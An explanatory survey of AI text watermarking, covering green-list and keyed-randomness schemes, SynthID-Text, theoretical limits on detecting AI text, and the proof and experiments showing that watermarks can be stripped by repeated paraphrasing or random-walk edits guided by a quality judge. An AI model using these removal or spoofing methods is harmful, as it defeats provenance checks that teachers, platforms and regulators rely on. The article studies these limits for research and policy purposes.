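# Impossibility results for AI watermarking and the case against watermark mandates

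## How AI watermarks work and what "strong" means

A watermark for AI-generated content is a hidden statistical signal that a provider embeds while its model generates text, images or audio, and that a matching detector can find later. Supporters hope to use watermarks to trace machine-written propaganda, catch undisclosed chatbot use in schoolwork and keep synthetic text out of training data. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate. Two 2023 papers gave reasons to doubt that such marks can serve these purposes. Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit on how well any detector can tell AI text from human text. *Watermarks in the Sand*, by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, proved that under certain assumptions an attacker can remove any watermark without making the output worse.

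### The choice of the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, a score called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

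In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the model has written "The weather today was cold and". "Sugary" is very unlikely to come next, but "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, and a random number determines which one the model uses. A long answer contains many such choices, none of which matters much. A watermark ties those choices to a pattern that a detector can later check.

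### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known way to do this. Before drawing each token, the software hashes the previous one, converting it into a fixed but random-looking number. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list holding the rest. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and then draws as usual. Because the split depends only on the previous token and a known procedure, a detector can rebuild the list for every position from the text, without the model or the prompt.

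Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ = 2. A 50:50 choice between a green word and a red one becomes about 88:12. A red word with a probability of 99.9 per cent stays above 99 per cent, so the scheme almost never changes a choice with one obvious answer. A simpler version in the same paper bars red tokens outright, which can stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

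To test a text of T tokens, the detector counts the green ones, G. A writer who knows nothing of the lists hits green a fraction γ of the time, so the expected count is γT and the standard deviation is √(Tγ(1−γ)). The z-score measures how many standard deviations the count lies above chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

With T = 200 and γ = 0.25, an unmarked text has 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 6.12. A text with 88 green tokens has z = 38/6.12 ≈ 6.2, and fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would score that high. A text with 60 green tokens has z ≈ 1.6, and roughly one unmarked text in twenty reaches that score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which here means at least 75 green tokens and about 3 false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts.

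The arithmetic assumes that tokens are independent trials, which is false when phrases repeat. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name thirty times gains thirty green tokens from one random assignment. Counting each repeated pair only once fixes this.

In the paper's test, a small open model generated texts of about 200 tokens. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, the detector caught 99.4 per cent of 505 watermarked texts. With δ = 1, it caught 72.9 per cent. It flagged no human text in either run, but some 500 texts are far too few to confirm the false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, which rests on the statistical argument.

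### Keyed randomness

Unlike green lists, which slightly change the model's probabilities, a second family of watermarks changes only the source of the random numbers. It goes back to November 2022, when the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a scheme he had devised while on leave at OpenAI. He gave the exact rule a few months later in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023).

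The rule uses a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and the last few tokens and returns numbers that look random to anyone without the key. Each candidate token i has a probability p_i from the model and receives a number r_i between 0 and 1 from the function. The software picks the token with the largest value of r_i^(1/p_i). Suppose "grey" has probability 0.6 and draws r = 0.5, while "overcast" has probability 0.4 and draws r = 0.9. The values are 0.31 and 0.77, so the software picks "overcast". A token with probability 0.001 and the same draw of 0.9 would score 0.9^1000, which is practically zero.

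To someone without the key, each token still appears with exactly the probability the model gave it. This is because −ln(r_i)/p_i behaves like a random waiting time with rate p_i, and the rule selects the token with the shortest wait. When the waits are independent, token i has the shortest one with probability p_i.

The detector cannot compute the p_i because it has neither the prompt nor the model, but it can use the key to recompute r for every token. It then adds up ln(1/(1−r)) over the text. In unmarked text each term averages 1, so 200 tokens total about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. Marked text scores higher because the chosen tokens tend to have r close to 1. The required length of text grows with the inverse square of the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices are, so halving the entropy quadruples the length. A few hundred tokens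 were enough for OpenAI's prototype.

OpenAI never released it, partly out of fear that customers would leave for an unmarked competitor, Aaronson later recalled in *Theory and AI Alignment*. Google DeepMind put a similar method into its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The software hashes the last four tokens together with the key and uses the result to derive several functions, each of which assigns every token a 0 or a 1. It then draws a batch of candidate tokens from the model's distribution and pairs them off. The first function decides the first round, the second function decides the next, and so on, with ties broken at random, until one token remains.

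In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, Raschka gives an example of a three-round tournament between tokens. "Grey" has the values 1, 0, 1 and "overcast" has 0, 1, 0. They meet in the final, where only the third value counts, so "grey" wins. The detector recomputes these values for each token and averages them over the whole text. Unmarked text averages about one half, and marked text averages higher.

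The model proposes every word that enters the tournament, and with two competitors per match, the output distribution equals the original one when averaged over the random seeds. Users seem not to notice the difference. Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and compared about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 per cent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant. However, the distributions are guaranteed to match only on average, and under one fixed key and context the tournament favours particular words. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) reports that a statistical test built for green-list schemes also detects SynthID-Text in an open model, so the two families are more alike than their descriptions suggest.

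Claude's text watermark, which Anthropic described in August 2026, is a version of SynthID-Text. It uses a key and a few preceding words, instead of a random number, to choose between words such as "overcast" and "grey".

### Text with one right answer

All these schemes work only where the model has more than one acceptable way to continue. On AXRP, Aaronson gave the example of asking a model for the first 200 prime numbers. A person and a model who answer correctly will produce the same list, so a detector that flags the model's copy will also flag the person's, and changing the list to add a signal would make it wrong. Anthropic makes the same point with Newton's *Principia*, where "Mathematica" is the only suitable next word, and adds that code and lightly proofread text carry less of the watermark.

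Memorised passages have the same problem. In one failure that Kirchenbauer and colleagues report, the watermarked model continued a newspaper's sports story almost word for word as published, and the text scored z = −1.13, below the average expected by chance. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer candidates for the next token. That leaves less room for a signal, so the problem may grow as models improve.

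### Error rates and keys

A detector's false negative rate is the probability that it misses output from the watermarked model, and its false positive rate is the probability that it flags content that did not come from that model. Raising the detection threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. In the green-list test with the weaker boost of δ = 1, moving the threshold from z = 4 to z = 5 increased the share of missed texts from 27 to 52 per cent.

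Most designers accept missing some watermarked text to keep false alarms rare. Among a million human-written essays, a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 would wrongly flag about 30, and a rate of 1 per cent would wrongly flag 10,000. *TextSeal* (2026), a watermarking paper from Meta, treats a calibrated false positive rate as essential for any legal use, because a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

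Zhang and colleagues define the false positive rate over the random choice of the key. For any fixed prompt and text, the chance that the detector flags the text under a randomly drawn key must stay below some small bound ε. This definition needs no assumption about how people write. It also implies that a key marks, on average, at most a share ε of the good answers to a prompt, so nearly all of them carry no mark. Their removal proof depends on this consequence.

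Only someone with the private key can run the detector in a secret-key scheme, while anyone can run it in a public scheme. Secrecy keeps attackers from seeing which tokens the pattern favours, but it forces everybody else to rely on the provider. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives two cases where this reliance is a problem: a person who wants to check a medical summary may not want to send it to an AI company, and a company accused in court of generating harmful text is a poor judge of whether the text bears its mark. Publishing the private key would remove this reliance but allow spoofing, since anyone could then plant the mark in text the model never wrote.

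Their solution is a digital signature, which the provider creates with a private key and anyone can verify with a public one. The software writes the signature into the text bit by bit, redrawing each block of tokens until the block's hash gives the required bit. Nobody without the private key can forge a new watermark. However, the watermark is fragile, because the detector needs an unbroken stretch of the original tokens.

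Most providers still keep their detectors closed, according to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic is a partial exception. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview open to regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some other eligible organisations.

### Strong and weak watermarks

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. Quality means how well the output answers the prompt. A student who wants an unmarked essay, for example, can use any essay that would earn the same grade, even if it makes different points from the original. This standard is demanding because the mark has to survive every change that leaves a good answer, including changes of content.

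A weak watermark is guaranteed to survive only a stated set of changes, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of edits. Green-list watermarks have this kind of guarantee. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider 1,000 tokens marked by the version that bars red tokens, with green and red lists of equal size, and an attacker who knows the lists and alters 200 tokens. Each alteration can turn two tokens red, the altered one and the next, because the next token's list depends on the altered one. At least 600 green tokens remain, compared with the 500 expected by chance, so z is still about 6.3.

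That calculation does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole text. Aaronson conceded in his first lecture that his scheme would survive a few inserted or deleted words but not a paraphrase by a second AI. Using a long window of text to feed the hash makes the pattern harder for outsiders to reconstruct, but a single changed token then scrambles the lists for several tokens after it.

Low error rates alone do not make a watermark strong. Suppose a provider appends "This text was generated by an AI model." to every answer. The detector never misses an untouched output, but anyone can defeat it by deleting that sentence, without reducing the quality of the answer. Zhang and colleagues use this example to argue that a definition of watermarking must include an attacker. Strictly, their false positive condition would rule the scheme out, because it covers every possible text, including human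 text that ends with the same sentence. Adding a secret random code to the sentence would fix that problem, but an attacker could still delete the sentence. The scheme also qualifies as a weak watermark, since it survives copying of the whole text. Calling a watermark weak is therefore not very informative unless one specifies which changes it must withstand.

### Signed metadata and style detectors

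Signed metadata is a note attached to a file that records where the file came from, with a cryptographic signature that outsiders cannot forge. The common standard is C2PA, which camera manufacturers and photo-editing software also use. Anthropic attaches these notes to image files that Claude produces and uses the watermark only for text. Because the note is separate from the content, taking a screenshot or changing the file format removes it. Text pasted from a chat window has no file to carry a note, but it keeps its watermark because the watermark is part of the wording.

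Detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram don't use a key. They look for patterns common in AI prose, such as frequent use of the word "quietly" (Anthropic's example). They can therefore check text from models that don't watermark their output, which watermark detectors can't do. But they have no random key to limit false positives, and Dathathri and colleagues warn that the false positive rate may be higher for people writing in a second language. These detectors also depend on a gap between human and machine writing that may narrow as models improve. The first of the 2023 results expresses that dependence as a mathematical bound.

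## The 2023 limit on detecting AI text

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two probability distributions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, one distribution might cover the essays that students could write on some topic, and the other the essays that a model could write. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of essays, between the chance that a model's essay falls in the set and the chance that a student's does. If the set with the largest difference contains 60 per cent of the model's essays and 50 per cent of the students', TV is 0.1.

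Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this distance to limit what any detector can achieve. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Their theorem is:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

### Why the bound holds

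At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. Its true positive rate is the chance that the model's output falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the chance that human writing does. By the definition of total variation distance (TV), the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, and it cannot exceed 1.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates and traces a curve inside a square with sides of length 1. AUROC is the area under this curve. The curve cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV on the left edge and climbs at 45 degrees to the top. The corner of the square above that line is a right triangle with two short sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from 1 gives the bound.

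| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text a detector can catch at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

A detector at the AUROC limit of 0.875 would miss about half of all AI text if it could wrongly flag only one human text in a hundred. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that when AI and human texts are equally common, the smallest possible share of wrong verdicts is (1 − TV)/2. At TV = 0.1 that is 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

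Sadasivan and colleagues show that for some pairs of distributions, the best detector's AUROC equals the bound. For other pairs, it is between (1 + TV)/2 and the bound, or between 0.55 and 0.595 when TV = 0.1.

### Whether better models are closer to human writing

The inequality holds for any two distributions, but the prediction that detection will keep getting harder also depends on the assumption that TV shrinks as models improve. Nobody can measure TV directly for real text because there are too many possible texts, so Sadasivan and colleagues tested the assumption indirectly. They trained small networks on artificial languages with known probabilities and found that larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They also sorted the vocabulary of GPT-2, a model from 2019, into five groups and compared sequences of groups in its output with those in web text. The estimated distance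 fell with each larger version of GPT-2.

Both tests used models trained purely to imitate their data. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, object that companies seldom want a model to write like a randomly chosen person. Companies want clear, factual text in a polished voice, which can be easy to tell from ordinary writing. However, someone who wants to avoid detection could train a model to imitate a particular group of people, and the bound would then apply to that model and group.

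### What a watermark changes

A watermark moves the model's output away from human writing by design. TV is at least as large as any detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. In the green-list test described earlier, that difference was about 0.99, so TV was high enough for the theorem to allow almost perfect detection. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be close to 1 for a watermarked model.

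This reasoning also applies to keyed-randomness watermarks, because they preserve the model's probabilities only on average over all keys, and the detector uses one key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the extreme case of a model with a fixed random seed, which produces only one text for each prompt, so its output distribution is very far from that of human writing.

Sadasivan and colleagues reply that no efficient detector can exploit this gap without knowing the seed, and that a user who wants to avoid detection can randomise the seed. They prove a version of the theorem for such detectors, with a negligible correction. The reply is sound for a detector without the key, or for a user who runs the model on their own computer, but it does not cover a provider that holds the key and controls how its model draws tokens.

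The bound therefore limits watermark detection only if rewriting brings the text back towards human writing. An appendix to the paper covers this case by comparing a machine's rewrites of a marked passage with people's rewrites of it. The chance that the detector flags a machine rewrite is at most the chance that it flags a human rewrite plus the TV between the two kinds of rewrite. If the detector flags 1 per cent of human rewrites and TV is 0.1, it can catch at most 11 per cent of machine rewrites.

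Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that when a machine rewrites text much as people do, a watermark detector must either miss the machine's output or falsely flag some human writing. But the people in this comparison are also rewriting watermarked text, and they may keep some of its phrases. A detector that flags their versions may be picking up real traces of the model's text, which a provider might not count as a mistake. So the watermark could remain detectable even when a machine rewrites exactly as people do.

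### Repeated rewriting in 2023

The same paper tested how well watermarks survived the rewriting models of the time. The main experiments used green-list watermarks on two open models, with 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. The researchers gave a model the openings of 1,000 news articles and had it continue each one with about 300 watermarked tokens. The articles' real continuations served as human text. Other language models then rewrote the watermarked passages up to five times.

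At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, repeated rewriting cut detection from 99.3 to 9.7 per cent. A single rewrite had less effect, lowering detection for the 13-billion-parameter model from 99.8 per cent to 80.7 per cent with one rewriting model and 54.6 per cent with another. Short texts were more vulnerable, and after repeated rewriting the detector did little better than guessing on passages of 50 or 100 tokens. In a separate test of a keyed-randomness watermark, five rewrites reduced detection from 98.8 to 26.4 per cent.

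Paid raters scored rewrites of 20 passages from 1 to 5. For the main rewriting model, 70 per cent of ratings for preserving content and 89 per cent of ratings for grammar were 4 or 5. The paper's introduction gives 77 per cent for content, which matches only the second round of rewriting. A content score of 4 allows minor factual errors, but some errors were larger. In one example from a second rewriting model, a report about Ireland's under-19 women's football team had become one about Northern Ireland's by the third rewrite, and its wins over Bulgaria and Greece had become wins over Spain and Scotland. Such changes might not matter to a spammer, but they probably would to a student or a journalist.

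The theorem does not explain these failures. In the keyed-randomness test, five rewrites removed most of the watermark's pattern but left the text statistically distinguishable from human writing. A simple detector that measures how predictable a text is to a language model still caught 47.6 per cent of the rewritten AI texts at 1 per cent false positives. That puts TV in the test at about 0.47 or more, and the theorem would have allowed an AUROC of about 0.86.

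Sadasivan and colleagues also showed that people can spoof a watermark without having its key.

### Evidence from many texts

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to work with. Their example is determining whether a person or a bot runs a social media account with many posts. Even if each post gives only weak evidence, hundreds together can be enough to tell.

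Suppose an account has n posts, all drawn independently from the same source. The distance that counts is then TV_n, the distance between whole collections of n human posts and n AI posts. A standard inequality, somewhat sharper than the one in the paper, gives:

TV_n ≥ 1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2)

The proof uses a second measure of how much two distributions overlap, which is the sum of √(human probability × AI probability) over all possible texts. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that have no text in common. For a single post, it is at most √(1 − TV²). The overlaps of independent posts multiply, so for n posts the overlap is at most (1 − TV²)^(n/2). TV_n is at least 1 minus the overlap, so it is at least 1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2).

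With TV = 0.1 and 500 independent posts, the overlap is at most 0.99^250, or about 0.08, so TV_n is at least 0.92. The best possible detector, at its best threshold, would then have false positive and false negative rates that add up to at most about 8 per cent, compared with at least 90 per cent for a single post. The number of posts needed grows with 1/TV², so at TV = 0.01 the same guarantee takes about 50,000 posts.

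This argument shows that a good detector exists, but not how to find it. The best detector compares how probable the posts are under the human and AI distributions, and nobody knows the human probabilities. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that detectors without a key fail mainly because nobody has a mathematical description of how human and AI text differ. A watermark adds a known difference that a detector can test for.

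Chakraborty and colleagues found that real detectors improve with more text. In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. Some of that gain may come from how they built the training pairs. If the scores followed bell curves, a second, equally informative passage would raise an AUROC of 0.73 only to about 0.81.

### When the samples are independent

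The calculation assumes that every text comes from the same source and that each adds new evidence. A platform investigating a suspected bot, or a company screening a website before using it as training data, may come close to meeting these conditions. A teacher with one essay does not, which is why *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) treats the classroom case as a one-shot problem. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a teacher can hardly ask a student to write several essays for one assignment, and that the owner of a bot account can write some of its posts by hand.

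Splitting a long essay into sentences does not solve the problem, because the sentences depend on each other. *Who Wrote This?* notes that a longer text may contain more evidence, but that the basic bound does not guarantee that the error shrinks towards zero.

Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to dependent sentences, but only when the dependence is weak. The extension divides a text into independent blocks and gives each block a number ρ, from 0 to 1, for how strongly each sentence depends on the earlier ones. If TV is 0.1 and each block has ten sentences, the proof works only when ρ is below about 0.056. Sentences in an ordinary essay probably depend on each other more strongly than that.

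### Traces in longer texts

A watermark detector can collect evidence within a single document because it knows which tokens to count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that rewriting usually weakens a watermark without erasing it, since people and machines tend to reuse names, long words and phrases from the original. If a fraction γ of tokens is green by chance, and rewritten tokens are green slightly more often, at a rate of γ(1 + ε), the number of tokens needed to reach a given z-score is:

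T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of z = 4, a rewritten text in which 30 per cent of tokens are green has ε = 0.2, and detection takes about 1,200 tokens. If only 27.5 per cent are green, detection takes about 4,800 tokens. Halving the remaining signal quadruples the length required, and if no signal remains, extra length does not help.

In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the detector's AUROC after machine rewriting stayed above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts of 600. These figures conflict less with the results of Sadasivan and colleagues than they seem to. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 catches only about a fifth of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

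Kirchenbauer and colleagues also asked 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked passages to remove the watermark, with gift cards for the best results. The students did better than the machines, but the detector still found the watermark after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The watermark in this test was stronger than in the machine tests, with a boost of δ = 4 instead of 2. Even so, the result suggests that a provider could sometimes recognise a rewritten report or a long series of posts from one source, although a rewritten product review would usually be too short.

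### Tests of SynthID-Text in 2025 and 2026

Later studies tested rewriting on SynthID-Text, the tournament watermarking scheme that Google uses in Gemini. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports that outsiders cannot easily measure the deployed version because Google's detector returns a verdict without a score. That study therefore used an open-source version on an open Google model, as did a larger test the following year.

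*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) reports the larger test, in which 58 of 59 rewrites of initially detected texts lost the watermark. The detector had caught only 6 of the 30 original texts, so all 59 rewrites came from at most six texts. Because the setup missed 80 per cent of unaltered output, the result is weak evidence of how a well-tuned watermark would perform.

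*SAMark* (2026) provides better evidence because its tests start with a detector that works. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, SynthID-Text's detector identified 99 to 100 per cent of untouched watermarked texts and about 23 to 59 per cent after various attacks. When the rewriting was made stronger, the detection rate fell from 23.8 to 10.4 per cent. The paper proposes a rival watermark that relies more on meaning than on individual words, and reports that its detection rate stayed nearly constant in the same comparison. The rival's developers ran these tests, so they had an interest in the outcome.

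Tamim and Khan cite similar figures from WaterPark, a 2025 benchmark of ten watermarks by Liang and colleagues. Moderate rewriting lowered SynthID-Text detection from 99.8 to 49.8 per cent, and one pass through a general chat model brought detection of every watermark below 30 per cent. Detection also varied widely with the model being watermarked. Under the same attack, the rate for green lists was 85.8 per cent on one model and 33.4 per cent on another.

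*VOW* (2026) introduced another new watermark and reported that its detection rate fell below 10 per cent after either of two chat models, one of them recent, rewrote the text. None of the schemes in the comparison remained reliably detectable after rewriting.

These studies used particular watermarks and rewriting models, and all came out before Anthropic described Claude's version of SynthID-Text in August 2026. They suggest that a determined user can probably remove today's token-based watermarks from short texts, but they don't rule out a better design. Zhang and colleagues tried to rule one out with a proof that covers every watermark meeting their assumptions.

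## The proof that strong watermarks can be removed

Zhang and colleagues built their proof around an attack. The attacker starts from a marked answer and makes small random changes, keeping a change only if the answer is still at least as good as the original. After enough changes, the result is a random good answer, which rarely carries the mark. The attacker does not need the key, the detector, or knowledge of which watermark the provider uses.

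The proof rests on four premises:

- The detector's false positive rate, taken over the random choice of key as before, is at most ε_pos for every prompt and answer.
- The attacker has a quality oracle, meaning some way to judge how well a text answers the prompt.
- The attacker has a perturbation oracle, meaning some way to make small random changes, each of which keeps the quality with probability at least ε_pert.
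- Such changes can lead from any good answer to any other through good answers only. After a certain number of steps, the mixing time, the current text no longer depends on the starting text.

### A random walk over good answers

For example, the good answers to a prompt might all follow one template, with ten places where either of two words would do, giving 2^10 = 1,024 good answers. The key marks ten of them at random, and the watermarked model always returns one of those ten. A random key has just under a 1 per cent chance of marking any given good answer.

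At each step the attacker picks one of the ten places at random and flips a coin to choose its word. Once the attacker has picked every place, coin flips have set all ten words, and each of the 1,024 answers is equally likely. After 80 steps, the chance that the attacker has missed some place is at most 10 × 0.9^80, or about 0.2 per cent. The chance that the detector flags the final text is therefore at most 1.2 per cent, down from 100 per cent at the start. If half of the proposed changes had spoiled the answer, the attacker would have rejected them and needed about 160 proposals instead of 80.

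The general proof works the same way. The provider draws the key independently of the attacker's random changes, so the distribution that the walk converges to does not depend on the key. By the first premise, the detector flags a text from that distribution with probability at most ε_pos. Tolerating more false positives would not help the provider, because a detector that caught half of the attacked texts would also flag half of the texts drawn from the same distribution by someone who never saw the model's answer.

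The final text can still depend on the key through its quality. The attacker requires it to be at least as good as the marked text, which the key helped to select, so a provider could hide a signal in the quality level. The effect is small if quality has only a few grades. With five grades and ε_pos at 1 per cent, the detector could flag at most about 5 per cent of the final texts. An attacker who fixes the required grade in advance avoids the problem.

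### What the theorem guarantees

Under these premises, the main theorem shows that the attacker succeeds with probability of about (1 − ε_pos)/2. The attacker succeeds if the detector no longer flags the text and the text is no worse than before. The attack takes on the order of t_max/ε_pert calls to the perturbation oracle, where t_max is the longest mixing time for any prompt and model that the theorem covers. With a false positive rate of 10 per cent and changes that keep the quality half the time, the attacker succeeds about 45 per cent of the time.

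The factor of one half comes from how much mixing the theorem assumes. It requires the walk to mix only among answers of at least median quality, and the model's own answer may fall below the median half the time. An extended version of the theorem replaces the median with the v-th percentile:

success = (1 − v/100) × (1 − ε_pos) × (1 − ε_dist) × P(enough accepted changes)

Here ε_dist is the remaining distance between the walk's position and its settled distribution. If v = 5, both error terms are 0.01, and the attacker makes enough attempts, the success probability is about 93 per cent. As v and ε_dist shrink, this probability approaches 1 − ε_pos, the most that an attacker without the key can expect. Reaching these higher probabilities requires the walk to mix over a wider range of quality.

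### Tests on Llama-2-7B

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on Llama-2-7B, an open model that they had continue news articles with about 200 watermarked tokens. A weaker open model proposed the changes, and other models checked the quality.

| Watermark | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4 judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.088 |
| Unigram, a green-list variant with a guarantee against limited edits | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.081 |
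| EXP, a keyed-randomness scheme | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.068 |

GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, compared each attacked text with its original. A strong preference for the attacked text counted as +1, a strong preference for the original as −1, and anything else as 0. An average score of −0.088 means that strong preferences for the original outnumbered strong preferences for the attacked text by about 9 in every 100 comparisons. The averages cover only texts that were successfully attacked, and they don't reflect any loss of quality that GPT-4 considered slight.

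Unmarked text has an average z-score of 0, so the walks had probably not mixed when they stopped. The researchers ran them just long enough to bring the average below 1.645, the threshold for 5 per cent false positives. Because the green-list average was 1.63, many individual texts may still have been above that threshold, though probably few would have reached the stricter threshold of 4. The experiment shows that repeated small changes can weaken a watermark, but it doesn't show that real text meets the theorem's mixing condition.

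A control tested whether the weaker model could have written the articles itself. The model wrote 40 continuations alone, and GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text every time. But the attack also used GPT-3.5 to check quality, and GPT-3.5 could probably have written articles at least as good as Llama-2-7B's, so the control doesn't show that an attacker with only weak models would succeed.

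The same method worked on two image watermarks. The average p-value, the probability that an unmarked image would score as high, rose from about 0.00002 to 0.21 for one and from 0.000006 to 0.06 for the other. The GPT-4 scores were −0.14 and −0.09. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary because the model proposing the changes was not much weaker than the models that made the images.

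### Whether an attacker can judge quality

The case for the quality oracle is that checking work is usually easier than producing it. *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking* (Barak, 2023), a short talk about the proof, suggests that a student could ask the watermarked model itself to grade each version of an essay. *Watermarking in the Sand* (Edelman, Zhang and Barak, 2023) points out that a grade or a yes-or-no answer is too short to carry a watermark, so marking the model's output does not stop anyone from using the model as a judge.

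Checking text may be harder than writing it when facts matter. A judge model without the right date will accept a wrong one, and such errors can build up over hundreds of steps. Even in an essay, the judge can miss a mistake. One sample prompt was to discuss the claim that beginners are more likely than experts to make important contributions, which appeared in the attacked essay as "the beginner is king".

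Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested the premise. They collected 795 human judgments on whether changes preserved a text's quality and compared automated judges with them. The best automated judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4o, had an F1 score (which counts both false approvals and missed ones) of 77.4 per cent. They then attacked three watermarks using seven kinds of change. On average, the attacks removed the watermark in 26.1 per cent of cases, or 10.5 per cent after people checked the results for quality.

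These averages understate what a selective attacker could do, because they include several methods that almost never worked. The most successful combination removed the watermark 74.7 per cent of the time, and did so with quality intact an estimated 48.6 per cent of the time. Human reviewers saw at most 20 texts per combination and rejected a text whenever they preferred the original, which will sometimes happen by chance even when two texts are equally good. The judge models dated from 2025 or earlier, and better ones would probably raise the success rates.

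For program code, *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that a general quality oracle cannot exist, because Rice's theorem, from computability theory, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves as a prompt asks. Approximate checks are possible but take a lot of computation. One test system generates about 1,000 extra inputs for each task, with a one-hour limit on computing time. An attacker can avoid much of this checking by making only changes that are known to be safe, such as renaming variables, but those changes lead to only some of the good programs.

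### Whether the walk mixes

Zhang and colleagues assume that the walk mixes reasonably fast. They did not measure its mixing time for real text. They cite a standard bound:

t ≤ O( 1/(1 − g) × log(1/(π_min × ε_dist)) )

The number g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the table of probabilities for moving between good answers. The closer g is to 1, the slower the mixing. π_min is the probability of the rarest good answer in the settled distribution. The table has a row for every good answer, so it is far too large for anyone to compute g. If the mixing time were astronomically long, the theorem would still be true, but no attacker could use it.

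Small changes may also fail to connect all the good answers. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a story prompt that both *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would answer well. Editing one into the other a few words at a time would produce muddled mixtures that a strict judge would reject. A watermark could exploit such gaps. For example, if a prompt allowed a hundred equally good plots and the key determined which one the model used, the false positive rate would be about 1 per cent, but a walk that stayed within that plot would not remove the watermark.

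Zhang and colleagues reply that a watermark needs a large set of good answers, so a prompt that leaves no room to change the answer leaves no room for a watermark either. This is true of a sum with one correct result, but it does not settle the case of the hundred plots, where the provider needs many good answers but does not need small edits to connect them. An attacker could instead make larger changes that turn one plot into another, though these are harder to make without losing quality.

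Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether mixing happens in practice. They took two answers to the same prompt, ran a walk from one of them, and asked a language model which answer the altered text came from. If the walk had fully mixed, the model could only have guessed. In 4,555 tests, on walks of 100 to 1,000 steps, Llama-3.1-70B was right 98.8 per cent of the time. The paper's headline figure of 100 per cent comes from passing the 53 failures to stronger models.

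This is good evidence that these walks had not mixed, but replacing enough green tokens defeats a green-list detector even if the story is still recognisable. Slow mixing therefore weakens the claim that the attack works on every possible watermark, but it offers little protection to the token-based watermarks that companies use now.

*Disappearing Ink* proves a mixing bound for a simplified model of code in which each editable place changes independently. For a segment of l tokens, the number of steps needed for mixing grows no faster than l³ at a fixed accuracy. The bound applies only within the set of programs that the chosen safe changes can reach. There is no comparable result for ordinary prose, partly because changing one sentence often requires changing others.

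### Quality without the original meaning

Most earlier attacks tried to preserve a text's meaning. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker cares only about its quality. For example, someone who requests a fake news story may not care which invented witness it quotes. A general proof also requires this looser standard, because a provider could hide the watermark in the names of a story's characters, and then nobody could remove it without changing the names.

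The standard suits a student or a propagandist better than someone who needs one specific text. A lawyer who has approved the wording of a contract cannot replace it with a different contract of equal quality. If the prompt specifies every detail that matters, a judge of quality can reject any text that changes them, and the model cannot vary them to embed a watermark either. But people often decide which details matter only after reading the answer.

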